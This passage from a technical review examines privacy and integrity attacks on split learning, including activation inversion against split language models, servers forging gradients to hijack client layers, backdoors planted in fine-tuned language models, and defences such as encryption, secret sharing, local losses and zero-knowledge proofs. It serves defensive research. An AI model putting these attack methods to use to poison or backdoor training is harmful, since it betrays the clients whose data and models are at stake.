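The defence barely reduced Llama-3's performance. With DeepSeek, it removed most of the benefit of joint training, so the defended model was only slightly better than one whose client had trained its last layers alone. On the other two datasets, about half of DeepSeek's benefit remained.

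On Llama-3, an attacker that also estimated the unknown scale did no better than the standard attack. But *Gradient Mirage* alters only the gradient. The client still sends its activations unaltered, and they leaked more than the gradient in the GPT-2 experiment.

Jin and colleagues designed PrivPair to protect the activations. They argue that ordinary noise can't work well because the server's decoder is the same model the client is trying to improve. Noise strong enough to stop the model from predicting the text also stops it from learning, while training with weaker noise improves the decoder. In their tests, BiSR still scored 0.95 or higher when noise was added to the activations.

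PrivPair adds two small networks on the client. The first distorts the activations before the client sends them. The second uses the client's record of that distortion to correct what the server returns, so the last layers receive roughly the input they expect. The client trains both together on unrelated public text. The server's layers stay frozen, since training them on distorted activations would spoil them for later use. With PrivPair, the BiSR attack's scores fell to between 0 and 0.27, and accuracy on the two classification tasks fell by at most 4.5 points.

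The evaluation did not retrain BiSR's decoder on distorted activations. Jin and colleagues reason that the server can't produce pairs of known text and distorted activations, because the distorting network never leaves the client. FORA doesn't need such pairs. It builds a copy of the client's network from the stream of activations and a set of similar examples, so it could treat the client's first layers and the distorting network as a single network to copy. The server would already know most of that network. FORA has worked only on images here, so its success on text is uncertain, but PrivPair still needs to be tested against this kind of adaptive attack.

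### Hijacking a split language model

In all these language-model experiments, including the GPT-2 attack, the attacker only observes. BiSR, *Gradient Mirage* and PrivPair assume a semi-honest server. The decoy study's threat model includes a fully compromised server and the study lists active interference as a possible attack, but the researchers did not run one. None of this work demonstrates a server using false gradients to take over the first layers of a split language model, or tests a defence against it. Ersoy and colleagues did plant a backdoor in a jointly fine-tuned language model, but they did it by having one party alter its own layers.

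A server has little reason to hijack an undefended language model just to read the client's text, because it can recover almost all of it passively. Hijacking would matter more if the client blocked passive recovery, and neither *Gradient Mirage* nor PrivPair was built to prevent it. Under *Gradient Mirage*, the client's first layers still learn from whatever gradient the server returns. Dividing the gradient by 1,750 doesn't help, because the server can multiply it by the same number. Under PrivPair, the server also distributes the weights of the client's layers at the start of each round, so a malicious server could replace them without forging a gradient.

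Replica-median, one of the methods Politis and Pappas tested, is meant for servers that may be dishonest. The client trains through three separate copies of the server's layers and uses the median of their outputs, which stays correct as long as only one copy is malicious. The method barely affected perplexity or the share of tokens an observer could recover. Those measurements concern leakage, so they don't show whether the median would stop a malicious copy that forged its gradients instead of its outputs.

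## Hiding the activations with cryptography

Several research groups have redesigned split learning so that the server computes on activations it cannot read and therefore cannot decode. If the hiding works, it blocks both the passive attacks and the inference phase of FSHA. However, most of this work proves security only against a semi-honest server, and a hijacking server is malicious.

### Three ways to compute on hidden numbers

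Homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In a toy version, the client hides each number by adding a random multiple of a secret number, say 101. It might send 3 as 710 (3 + 7 × 101) and 4 as 206 (4 + 2 × 101). The server adds these to get 916 or multiplies them to get 146,260. The client divides the result by 101 and keeps the remainder, which is 7 for the sum and 12 for the product. Real schemes also add noise, which grows with every multiplication and eventually makes the result unreadable.

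Secret sharing splits each number between two servers. For example, a client can split 7 into 12 and −5. If each server doubles its share, the results are 24 and −10, which add up to 14. Real schemes draw the shares at random from a fixed range of numbers that wraps around, so one share alone reveals nothing. To multiply two shared numbers, the servers must exchange messages, which they mask with random numbers prepared in advance, called Beaver triples.

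Function secret sharing splits the function instead of its input. For example, 3x can be split into 10x and −7x. On the input 4, the two servers get 40 and −28, which add up to 12. Real schemes can split functions such as ReLU so that neither part alone reveals the function.

### A training round on encrypted heartbeats

In *A More Secure Split*, Khan, Nguyen and Michalas (2023) applied homomorphic encryption to label-private split learning. Their network sorts heartbeats from electrocardiograms into five classes. The client holds two convolutional layers and the final softmax, which turns the five class scores into probabilities. The server holds a single fully connected layer with weights W.

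1. The client computes the activations A for a batch of heartbeats, encrypts them and sends them to the server.
2. The server multiplies the encrypted activations by W, adds its biases and returns the encrypted scores.
3. The client decrypts the scores and computes the loss with its private labels.
4. The client sends the server two unencrypted gradients of the loss: G, with respect to the scores, and M, with respect to W.
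5. The server updates W using M, and returns the gradient for the activations, GWᵀ, also unencrypted.
6. The client updates its convolutional layers.

The server has only one layer because the encryption scheme, CKKS, supports additions and a limited number of multiplications. A second layer would normally need a non-linear function between the two, and the server could only approximate that function.

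#### What the two gradients reveal

The encryption protects the activations on their way to the server, but step 4 reveals them. By the chain rule, M = AᵀG, so for a single heartbeat, every entry of M is an activation multiplied by an entry of G. If the entry of M is 0.1 and the entry of G is 0.05, the activation is 0.1 / 0.05 = 2.

Nguyen, Khan and Michalas (2023) demonstrated this in *Split Without a Leak*, using the code of *Split Ways* (2023), a shorter paper on the same protocol. The server requested batches of five heartbeats, which made G a five-by-five table, and solved the equation for A. The recovered activations looked very similar to the real ones, and parts of them resembled the original heartbeat signals.

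The server can work out all the activations from the usual batch of four heartbeats, because four rows of G are normally independent. Each row is proportional to the cross-entropy gradient p − y, so its entries add up to zero, and a five-by-five G therefore has no exact inverse. The server can also read off the labels, because the only negative entry in each row of p − y marks the true class.

#### A repair that leaves a gap

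In the repaired protocol of Nguyen and colleagues, the client sends only G. The server computes M itself from the encrypted activations, so both M and the updated weights are encrypted. To clear the noise that builds up in the weights, the server adds a secret mask to them and sends them to the client. The client decrypts the masked weights and returns them, and the server removes the mask.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that this closes the leak, but they ran their attack only on the earlier protocol. In the repaired version, the server knows its unencrypted weights before and after each update. Because the server uses plain gradient descent, the difference is −ηM. It can therefore compute M and, since it still receives G, solve for the activations as before. Rounding errors in the encrypted arithmetic would make the result less accurate, but they aren't designed to hide the activations.

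A malicious server has a simpler method, which is to mask the encrypted activations instead of its weights and send those to the client for decryption. The client can't tell masked activations from masked weights, so it decrypts and returns them. The server then removes the mask and has the activations, without knowing the key. Nguyen and colleagues exclude this attack by assuming that the server performs all its operations as defined.

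*A More Secure Split* describes its proof as covering malicious attackers, but the attacker in that proof is an outsider who listens to the connection between client and server and tampers with messages, without colluding with either side. Digital signatures and timestamps stop this outsider, but they don't protect the client from the server, because the server signs its own messages.

#### The price of encryption

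The table compares the methods on MIT-BIH, a collection of 26,490 heartbeats, half of which are used for training. Time and traffic are for one pass through the training data.

| Method | Accuracy | Time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain split learning | 88.06% | 8.6 seconds | 33 MB |
| Encrypted, both gradients sent | 85.41% | about 13,700 seconds | 4.49 TB |
| Encrypted, repaired | 83.49% | 8,101 seconds | 240 GB |

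Khan and colleagues' best setting lost 2.65 percentage points of accuracy, took about 1,600 times as long as plain split learning and sent about 136,000 times as much data, or roughly 340 megabytes for a heartbeat of 128 numbers. The repair cut the traffic considerably. It did worse on PTB-XL, a larger heart dataset, where it reached 58.7% accuracy against 67.7% for plain split learning and each pass took more than a day.

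These protocols also have only one client, so nobody gains from pooled data. The whole network has 2,061 weights, and a client can train it alone in 4.8 seconds per pass. The experiments show that training on encrypted activations is possible, but a hospital in this position would have no reason to involve the server.

*CURE* (2024) instead encrypts the server's weights under the client's key. The server runs the first layers and the client runs the last ones. If the server holds the data in readable form, this protects only the labels. Zhu and colleagues think that running a server's full forward and backward passes under encryption takes too much computation to be practical. They also argue that joint computation on secret data defeats the purpose of split learning, which is efficiency.

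### Masked activations and two servers

*Make Split, not Hijack* (Khan, Budzys and Michalas, 2024) reduced the overhead with function secret sharing and two servers. The client runs two convolutional layers on unencrypted data to obtain the activations z. It then draws a random mask α and sends z + α to both servers. The servers hold shares of the remaining layers and use Beaver triples for the two fully connected layers.

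For each ReLU, each server holds one of two keys to a function with the mask built in, but neither server knows the mask. Suppose a value is 4 and its mask is 10, so both servers see 14. The function subtracts 10 and replaces a negative result with 0. One server might compute 31 and the other −27, which add up to the correct answer, 4.

The servers compute the loss from the client's labels, backpropagate on shares and send the client the gradient for the activations. The client then updates its layers as in ordinary split learning.

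The experiments used MNIST and ten passes through the data. The table gives the range over the best three of ten runs for each method.

| Method | Accuracy | Training time | Data sent in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain split learning | 99.2–99.3% | 1.4 minutes | 667 MB |
| Split, server layers shared | 96.9–97.3% | 161–220 minutes | 1,336 MB |
| Whole network shared | 96.7–97.3% | 1,191–1,289 minutes | 3,865 MB |

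Compared with sharing the whole network, the split version sent 2.9 times less data at about the same accuracy. Khan and colleagues report that it was over seven times faster, which is true of the fastest runs, but the averages of the three runs differ by a factor of 6.5. The traffic figures exclude the keys and other material the servers need beforehand, which came to 0.12 megabytes per batch for the split version and 10.6 for the whole network. If every batch needs fresh material, the totals are about 1.9 and 53 gigabytes, so the saving in traffic is much larger than the published one.

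The protocol was still more than 100 times slower than plain split learning. It also depends on the two servers not colluding, because their keys together reveal the mask and therefore the activations. A client has to find two operators it trusts not to cooperate, whereas ordinary split learning needs only one operator.

#### Keeping the labels private

The same group extended the method to label-private split learning in *Split Happens* (Khan, Budzys and Michalas, 2025). They tested two small networks on three datasets. The results below are for the smaller network.

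| Dataset | Plain accuracy | Protected accuracy | Plain time | Protected time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 97.2% | 1.4 minutes | 171 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.7% | 79.2% | 1.5 minutes | 362 minutes |
| CIFAR | 65.8% | 45.8% | 1.2 minutes | 570 minutes |

Function secret sharing need not cause the 20-point loss on CIFAR, because accuracy fell only from 66.0% to 65.6% when the researchers shared the whole network. Something about combining the method with the split caused the loss, which also occurred with the earlier label-sharing protocol. The researchers report the drop but don't explain it.

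### What the proof against hijacking shows

*Make Split, not Hijack* includes a proof that the feature-space hijacking attack (FSHA) can't succeed if the attacker is semi-honest and controls at most one of the two servers. But a semi-honest attacker returns the agreed gradient, and FSHA consists of returning a different one. The result is therefore true by definition, and would also hold for split learning without cryptography.

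The argument shows only that one server's key doesn't reveal which function the two servers share. From this, Khan and colleagues infer that an attacker can't understand the server's layers well enough to manipulate the client. But an FSHA server doesn't need the agreed layers, so keeping them secret doesn't address the attack.

The protocol's protection comes from the mask α. If a new α is drawn uniformly at random for every activation, and addition wraps around within the number system, z + α is equally likely to take any value, whatever z is. One server alone then can't decode the activations, even with a perfect decoder. This defeats passive attacks such as PCAT and FORA, which *Split Happens* (Khan et al.) discusses. A semi-honest security proof is appropriate for those attacks.

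Neither proof shows that the client's layers learn the agreed task. The client uses the sum of the two servers' shares of the gradient, and nothing in the protocol checks that sum.

### Steering without reading

In the one-weight example from the start, an honest server returned a gradient of 0.4. Two servers might hold this as 5.1 and −4.7. If the first server sends 1.7 instead of 5.1, the client receives −3, the same forged gradient as before. The first server knows it has shifted the gradient by −3.4, even though it doesn't know the honest value.

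A malicious server can add any vector e to the gradient of an activation vector z. If e is the same every time, the client in effect minimises the agreed loss plus e·z, so its activations drift in the direction −e. In *Make Split, not Hijack*, the servers also know the labels, so an attacker could choose a different direction for each class. This is enough to ruin the model or distort what it learns.

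In its original form, FSHA needs unmasked activations, because the discriminator uses each one to work out which way to push it. A single server receives only masked activations, so Khan and colleagues are probably right that it can't run that attack. But masking only prevents the server from reading the activations, and the server can still steer the client in other ways.

*Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (Jagielski, Rachuri et al., 2025) examines how far such blind manipulation can go. Multi-party computation (MPC) is joint computation on secret data, and "passively secure" means secure against semi-honest parties. The attacker in the paper can only add an error ε to a product xy, making it xy + ε, without knowing x or y. Nearly all passively secure protocols permit this.

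Small errors in the right places give the attacker considerable control. The servers usually compute a single hidden bit to decide whether a hidden number is positive, and an error in the last operation flips that bit. Subtracting a very large constant from a ReLU's input makes its output 0, whatever the input was. Adding a large constant to one score before the softmax makes the network appear certain of that class. Jagielski and colleagues used these steps to build attacks that shift, cancel or enlarge gradients during training.

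They used these attacks to corrupt models and to make them leak private data, in some cases exact training examples, with almost no risk of detection. An attacker who can't read the data during training may therefore be able to extract it later from the trained model. They simulated the attacks on unencrypted data, and in their setting the servers train the whole model on shared data. Split learning gives the attacker another target, the client's own layers, which learn directly from the gradient that the servers return.

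### Protocols for malicious servers

To stop such tampering, the servers can attach a hidden tag to every shared number, including those in the Beaver triples. In the SPDZ family of protocols, the tag is the number multiplied by a secret key that no party knows in full. If the key is 7, the number 5 has the tag 35. A server that changes the number to 6 would also have to change the tag to 42, which it can't do without guessing the key. Real keys are so large that a guess almost never succeeds. The parties check the tags before they use a result, and stop if one is wrong.

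If the client checked the tags on the returned gradient, it would detect any error added by one server. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) measured the overhead of such checks when verifying, rather than training, a small MNIST network. With general-purpose software, moving from semi-honest to malicious security raised the time from 183 to 586 seconds and the traffic from 1.26 to 10.88 terabytes. If the time rose by the same ratio for *Make Split, not Hijack*, its MNIST training would take 9 to 12 hours instead of about three. Plain split learning takes 1.4 minutes.

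Specialised protocols may do much better. The researchers' semi-honest method needed 4.3 seconds and 113 megabytes for the same verification, but they have not built a malicious-secure version. *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (2025) makes a broader comparison and reports a gap of about a factor of ten between weaker protocols and those that tolerate a malicious majority.

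Adding servers and assuming that most of them are honest reduces the overhead. According to *The Communication-Friendly Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning against Malicious Adversaries* (2024), the best three-server protocols have reduced the communication for a secure multiplication to six numbers, three of them sent in advance. The client then needs three independent operators, of whom at most one may be dishonest.

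Even full malicious security guarantees only that the servers compute the agreed function correctly. It doesn't stop a server from choosing harmful inputs. For example, a server that supplies the starting weights of its layers can choose weights that already contain a backdoor, and every tag will be correct. Proofs of correct computation and secure hardware have the same limit.

### Larger networks and language models

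The networks in these experiments have at most five layers with weights, while a language model has dozens of far larger ones. In their April 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues conclude that the overhead of homomorphic encryption currently rules it out for fine-tuning split language models. Shabbir and colleagues raise a similar concern about devices with little computing power.

Secret sharing comes closer. *TL++* (Batbaatar and Yoon, 2026) splits every activation and gradient into two shares that add up to the original value. A main server and a helper each run the server's layers on one share. This is exact for linear layers. If 3 is split into 5 and −2, doubling each share and adding the results gives 6, the same as doubling 3. It fails for a ReLU, which turns the shares into 5 and 0, and these add up to 5 instead of 3. The servers therefore need an extra protocol for each non-linear step,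 or the result is only an approximation.

On CIFAR-10, the exact version reached 90.9% accuracy, compared with 91.4% for an unprotected version with an earlier cut. Sharing roughly doubles the traffic at the cut, a much smaller increase than under homomorphic encryption. However, the protocol is exact only if the servers' part of the network is linear, so the cut must come late and the client must compute every non-linear layer.

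Batbaatar and Yoon also used their method to fine-tune BioGPT, a language model for medical text. Language models contain softmax and normalisation steps throughout, and both break the sum as a ReLU does. To get exact results without an additional protocol, a client would have to run those layers itself. The main server also sees the labels and outputs, so any private text used as labels would be exposed. The guarantee again assumes that the two servers follow the protocol and don't collude, so it doesn't cover a forged gradient.

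## Removing or verifying the server's gradient

Encryption and secret sharing hide the activations, but the client still trains on whatever gradient the server returns. Some other redesigns avoid using that gradient by having the client train its layers on its own loss or not train them at all. Others keep the gradient but require evidence that the server computed it correctly.

### A loss the client computes itself

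The client attaches a small output network a, often a single fully connected layer, to its own layers. This auxiliary network turns the activations z into a prediction, which the client compares with the label y. In ordinary split learning, the client's update is w ← w − ηJᵀg. With a local loss ℓ it becomes

w ← w − ηJᵀ ∂ℓ(a(z), y)/∂z.

The server's gradient g no longer appears, so nothing the server sends can change this update. Suppose the one-weight client from the start, with x = 2, w = 0.5, a label of 0.6 and a learning rate of 0.1, has an auxiliary weight of 0.5. Its activation is 1 and its prediction is 0.5. The gradient for the activation is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.6) = −0.05, so the new w is 0.51, even if the server sends −3 as the dishonest one did before.

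*Accelerating Federated Learning with Split Learning on Locally Generated Losses* (Han, Bhatti and colleagues, 2021) adapted this idea for SplitFed to save time. One round goes as follows.

1. The fed server sends each participating client the current client layers and auxiliary network.
2. The client runs a batch through its layers and sends the activations and labels to the main server.
3. The client updates its layers and the auxiliary network on its own loss, without waiting for a reply.
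4. Meanwhile, the main server trains the later layers on the activations and returns nothing.
5. The fed server averages the clients' layers and auxiliary networks, and the main server averages the versions of its own layers that it trained for different clients.

In the experiments, 300 of 1,000 clients took part in each round, and each held 50 or 60 images. The auxiliary layer made up 0.6% of the network for the two MNIST collections and 0.11% for CIFAR-10. The table gives the accuracy each method reached in the same training time, with the classes spread evenly across the clients.

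| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | 92.80% | 78.21% | 72.44% |
| SplitFed | 96.47% | 83.42% | 77.06% |
| Local loss | 97.73% | 86.70% | 80.72% |

Han and colleagues calculated the training time from assumed computing and transmission speeds, so their figures show that training with the local loss is faster under those assumptions, but not that it produces a better network. The method halves only the traffic at the cut, and clients still download and upload their layers every round. On CIFAR-10, those layers have almost a million weights and each client has only 50 images, so the total saving per round was probably well under half.

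*Decoupled Split Learning via Auxiliary Loss* (Zihad, Owino et al., 2026) compared ordinary split learning with training the client on a local loss, over 50 epochs. The experiments cut ResNet-110, a 110-layer image network, at three depths and trained it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with one, five and ten clients. Accuracy stayed close between the two methods throughout. At the earliest cut, ordinary split learning exchanged about 6.5 gigabytes per client, and the local loss saved nearly half of that. The local loss also reduced peak memory by up to 58%, but an epoch usually took somewhat longer because of the extra work on the auxiliary layer.

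Nair, Lin and colleagues (2025) warn in *FSL-SAGE* that clients trained on local losses get no feedback from the server and may lose accuracy. In their method, the client estimates the server's gradient. That estimate still depends on something the server supplies, so a dishonest server could use it to manipulate the client's training again.

Zihad and colleagues mention a milder compromise, in which the client adds the server's gradient to its own with a small weight λ:

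w ← w − ηJᵀ(∂ℓ/∂z + λg).

They set λ, the weight on the server's gradient, to 0 to save traffic. It should stay at 0 for security too, because a malicious server can offset any smaller weight by scaling up its forged gradient. If λ is 0.01, for example, the server can multiply the gradient by 100. Pasquini and colleagues defeated the distance-correlation penalty in the same way.

### What the main server and the fed server can still do

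These studies aimed to improve efficiency, and none of them tested an attack. The protection follows from the chain rule alone and covers only the main server's gradient.

In each round of the protocol by Han and colleagues, the fed server sends every client a full set of weights. If one operator runs both the fed server and the main server, it can send the clients an encoder for which it already has a decoder, without having to forge gradients. To prevent this, the clients would have to average their layers among themselves or give the task to someone they trust not to cooperate with the main server.

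The client can use the auxiliary network to test its layers without the server's help, but good accuracy wouldn't rule out such an encoder, because the server could have trained it both to classify images and to preserve them.

The activations also remain open to passive attacks such as FORA. Pasquini and colleagues attribute this problem to the networks being smooth functions, which makes them easier to invert. A local loss might make the activations slightly more or less revealing than ordinary training does, but finding out which would require running an inversion attack on them. The server can still plant a backdoor in its own layers, as in the Dullahan attack.

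### FedGKT: predictions in place of gradients

He, Annavaram and Avestimehr (2020), in *Group Knowledge Transfer*, had earlier designed a method called FedGKT that keeps some feedback from the server. The client has a complete small network, made up of a feature extractor (a single convolutional layer) and a classifier. The server has a large network that takes the extractor's outputs as its input. In each round:

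1. The client trains its small network on its own data for one epoch.
2. It sends the server the activations from its extractor, its own predictions and the labels.
3. The server trains the large network on these, typically for 20 epochs.
4. The server sends back its prediction for every example, which the client uses in the next round.

Both sides learn from the labels and from each other's predictions, a technique known as knowledge distillation. If p is the client's list of predicted probabilities and q the server's, the losses are

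L(client) = CE(p, y) + KL(q ‖ p)

L(server) = CE(q, y) + KL(p ‖ q).

CE is the cross-entropy with the true label. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two predictions agree and grows the more they differ. The table shows accuracy with 16 clients and a server network based on ResNet-56.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedGKT | 92.97% | 69.57% | 81.51% |
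| Federated learning | 92.88% | 68.09% | 81.62% |
| Large network, pooled data | 93.05% | 69.73% | 81.66% |
| Small network, pooled data | 78.94% | 37.67% | 67.72% |

He and colleagues compared FedGKT's accuracy with that of federated learning and of training on pooled data, but compared it with split learning only on traffic. A 32 × 32 pixel image produces about 64 kilobytes of activations. Split learning returns a gradient of the same size, while FedGKT returns ten numbers for a ten-class task. This halves the traffic per pass, and FedGKT also needed fewer passes.

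The feedback was essential to FedGKT. Without distillation in either direction, training diverged or accuracy stayed low, at around 40%. This seems to conflict with the good results of purely local losses. One likely reason for the difference is that FedGKT never averages the clients' extractors, so the server has to learn from 16 different ones, each trained on a small dataset.

#### How far false predictions can steer a client

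The server's predictions enter the client's loss, so the server still has some influence. In the simplest form of distillation, the gradient of the client's loss with respect to its final scores is

(p − y) + (p − q) = 2(p − (y + q)/2).

The client therefore trains towards the average of the true label and the server's prediction. Suppose the client is given an image of a cat and predicts 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for bird. If an honest server predicts 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the gradient is (−0.7, 0.55, 0.15), which pushes the client strongly towards "cat". If a dishonest server instead reports "dog" with probability 1, the gradient becomes (0.2, −0.4, 0.2), which pushes the client away from "cat".

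This influence is much weaker than a returned gradient. The client converts the server's scores into probabilities, so the server can't strengthen its influence by sending larger numbers. With ten classes, the server can push an image's activations in at most nine independent directions in a 16,384-dimensional space, and the client's classifier determines those directions. FSHA's discriminator needs to be able to push them in any direction. The client can also compare the server's predictions with its labels, and could ignore the server wherever the two disagree.

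A server could still try to teach the client one distinction, for example by slightly favouring one wrong class for men and another for women. He et al. did not test a dishonest server, so it is unknown how well this would work.

Such a server would have little reason to try, because FedGKT's cut is shallow, and shallow cuts are the easiest to invert passively. Its extractor is one convolutional layer, which turns the 3,072 values of a small colour image into 16,384 activations. He and colleagues suggest that sharing activations is intuitively safer than sharing a model or its gradients, but acknowledge that they have not analysed the leakage. The results of the passive attacks make their intuition hard to accept.

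### Layers that never change

The client can go further by taking the first layers of an existing network, freezing their weights, and letting the server train the rest. Nothing the server returns can then change the client's weights, and the client doesn't need to run a backward pass.

Freezing could also cut traffic more than a local loss does. *EcoFed* (2023) saves bandwidth by sending activations only periodically, for example every second round, and compressing them. With frozen layers, an image always produces the same activations, so the client needs to send them only once unless it alters its images during training.

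The client's security then depends on where the layers come from. If the server supplies them, it can present the encoder E from FSHA as a pretrained network. The client's activations are then exactly E(x), which the server's decoder was trained to invert, so the server gets the result of a hijacking without any training rounds.

Using layers from an independent public source prevents this but makes passive inversion easier, because the server can download the same layers, run its own images through them, and train a decoder on any number of the resulting pairs of images and activations. Split language models that start from public weights have the same weakness. Freezing also requires suitable pretrained layers, which are likely to exist for photographs and text but less likely for an unusual kind of scan.

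### Proving that a gradient is correct

A client that wants the accuracy of ordinary training can keep using the server's gradient but ask the server to prove that it computed the gradient correctly. A zero-knowledge proof would let the server do this without revealing its weights. Shabbir and colleagues list the lack of robust ways to verify training as one of split learning's main limitations.

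The server first publishes a commitment to its weights V, a short string that hides the weights but prevents the server from later claiming it committed to different ones. With every gradient g, the server then proves three statements.

1. g is the derivative of the agreed loss for the client's activations and labels and the committed weights V.
2. The server's new weights are V − η ∂L/∂V.
3. The next commitment contains those new weights.

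A sound proof system makes it practically impossible to prove a false statement. The client already has the activations and labels, so only the server's weights need to stay secret. In label-private split learning, the client could supply the loss gradient at the server's output instead of the labels, and the server would prove that it backpropagated this gradient correctly.

Checking a computation can take much less work than repeating it. Suppose a server claims that the matrices A = (1 2; 3 4) and B = (2 0; 1 2), written row by row, have the product C = (4 4; 10 8). To check this, the client picks a random vector, say r = (1, 2). It computes Br = (2, 5), then A(Br) = (12, 26), and compares the result with Cr, which is also (12, 26). If the server had written 9 in place of 8, Cr would be (12, 28) and the client would notice. If the entries of r are drawn at random from a large range, the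 check almost never misses an error. Proof systems apply a related test, the sumcheck protocol, to matrices that the verifier can't see. For functions such as softmax, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a public table.

#### A proof that any gradient would pass

*Verifiable Split Learning via zk-SNARKs* (Alaa, González Ferreiro and colleagues, 2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs directly to split learning. The client and server each attach a proof to what they send, and the recipient discards any message whose proof fails. The experiments used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with up to 1,000 clients. Generating the proofs slowed training, and larger proofs slowed it more.

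Alaa and colleagues write that the scheme protects against servers that manipulate gradients on purpose, but the equation they prove doesn't support this. It is

W′ = W + K·U,

where W and W′ are the public values before and after the update, K is a public weight and U is the sender's private contribution. The equation contains no loss, label or server layer. A server that wants to send a forged gradient of −3 sets U to −3 and computes W′ accordingly. The equation holds, and the proof is valid.

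*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that a proof certifies the relation its designers encoded, and it certifies a training task only if that relation links the model, the input and the computation. The scheme also assumes that the parties who generate and check the proofs are trustworthy. Alaa and colleagues note that clients and servers could do most of this work themselves, but that wouldn't fix the equation.

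#### What complete training proofs cost

Systems outside split learning prove the forward pass, the backward pass and the update. *zkDL* (2023) did this for an eight-layer network. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kaizen, which covers an entire training run with a single short proof. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cover fine-tuning that trains only a small set of weights added to a language model.

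| Work | One training step | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* | 10 million weights, 64 examples | Under 1 second | – |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | 10 million weights, 16 examples | 22 minutes | 0.1 seconds |
| Liao and colleagues | LoRA on a model of 13 billion weights, 1 example | 249 seconds, plus 554 for commitments | 3.7 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | LoRA, 2,048 tokens | 17 seconds | 0.008 seconds |

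This division of labour suits split learning, because the server has the computing power to produce the proofs and the client only has to check them. For a small network, the proving time may be acceptable. Proving one pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take at most about 13 minutes at zkDL's speed, but 48 days at Kaizen's. Proving 10,000 single-example steps on the 13-billion-weight model would take about 93 days on the one graphics processor that Liao and colleagues used.

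*zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers fourteen model configurations from 0.125 to 13 billion weights, which is still the upper end, but it adds up the costs of separately measured operations instead of proving whole training runs. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose a design for much larger models in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. They expect it to slow training by less than ten percent and estimate that a working prototype would take about 36 months. The design is meant for regulators who audit AI companies.

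Existing proofs of correct computation use exact whole-number arithmetic, while graphics processors round their results, so the proof covers a slightly different computation from the one the hardware performed. In split learning, the server would have to return the gradient from the proven computation, or the client would have to tolerate small differences.

#### Checking a random sample

The server could prove only a random sample of its steps. Liao and colleagues describe VeriML, an earlier system for simple models, in which the provider commits to its intermediate results and later proves randomly chosen steps. If a client demanded proof of one step in 20, a server that forged every gradient would have a 95% chance of facing at least one check within 59 steps. FSHA needs far more steps than that, around 1,000 even on handwritten digits.

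Unlike SplitGuard's false labels, these checks would work even against a server that knows about them, because the server must commit to each gradient before it learns which steps the client will pick. The client would have to demand the proofs before much data had leaked. A server that forged only ten gradients would have a 60% chance of avoiding detection, so sampling protects better against long attacks than brief ones.

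A trusted auditor can replace the proof. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the auditor repeats parts of the training and compares the results, after both sides have controlled the rounding differences between their machines. The paper reports that this is about 220 times more efficient per step than Kaizen. In split learning, however, the auditor would need the client's activations to repeat the server's work, and could try to decode them too.

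### What a correct gradient leaves open

A valid proof that the server computed its gradients from the agreed loss rules out FSHA, whose gradients come from a discriminator. It doesn't stop the server from reading the activations, and it doesn't cover what the server chose before training started.

A proof, like the tags in SPDZ, doesn't reveal a backdoor already in the starting weights. The server could also choose weights that train the client to preserve some detail of the image, and every gradient would still follow correctly from the agreed loss. For fine-tuning, the parties can require a public starting model, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* ties its proof to one. For training from scratch, the client and server could each contribute half of a random seed and generate the weights from it, so that neither side controls them.

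A server could also poison the network by inventing a client. The server's later layers learn from every client's activations, and a hospital cannot tell whether the other participants exist. The server could pose as a client, train on images with a trigger and false labels, and prove that it computed every update correctly. The honest clients would then receive correctly computed gradients from a poisoned network. To prevent this, the participants would need to know who the others are, and the proofs would have to cover which client supplied each batch.

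### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment would protect the activations as well as the gradient. It is a part of a processor that runs a program in isolation, with its memory encrypted, so even the machine's owner can't see or change what happens inside. The client uses remote attestation to verify that it is dealing with one.

1. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program it has loaded.
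2. It signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
3. The client checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the agreed training program.
4. The client opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected environment.

The client could then send activations and receive gradients as usual. As long as the isolation holds, the operator can't run a decoder on the activations or substitute a discriminator's gradient. The agreed program must also keep the activations inside the environment, because attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it is safe.

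The isolation has failed before. Programs can leak information through their timing and memory use patterns, and researchers have extracted attestation keys from Intel's SGX, a widely used version of the technology. An operator with such a key can sign the right fingerprint for a program that runs without isolation. Physical attacks are also a more serious concern than with an outside hacker, because the operator has the machine in its own building and as much time as it likes.

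The technology also requires clients to trust the manufacturer instead of the server operator. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that a handful of companies own the designs, which matters most to states that don't trust one another's suppliers. A hospital that already relies on these companies' processors may find it easier to trust the companies than an unknown server operator.

None of the split learning systems described above runs its server in such an environment, so they provide no measured overhead to compare with that of proofs. Older environments protected only the main processor, which is slow for training large networks, but newer graphics processors, such as Nvidia's H100, have their own protected mode. The server would still run its layers once per batch and would not need to generate a proof, so the overhead should be far below that of the cryptographic methods. A direct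 test would need to include the encrypted transfer of activations and gradients in every round, since split learning exchanges data much more often than a job that loads its dataset once.

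## The case for patching and the case for redesign

Proofs, secure hardware and secret sharing all change what the server has to do, while detectors leave the protocol unchanged and add a check on the client's machine. Researchers disagree about whether such a check can be enough.

Pasquini and colleagues argue that a server can always lead the client's network into an insecure state as long as it influences what that network learns. They saw no way to remove this influence "without rethinking the entire protocol from scratch". They also thought attacks would be difficult to detect, because a client knows only part of the network.

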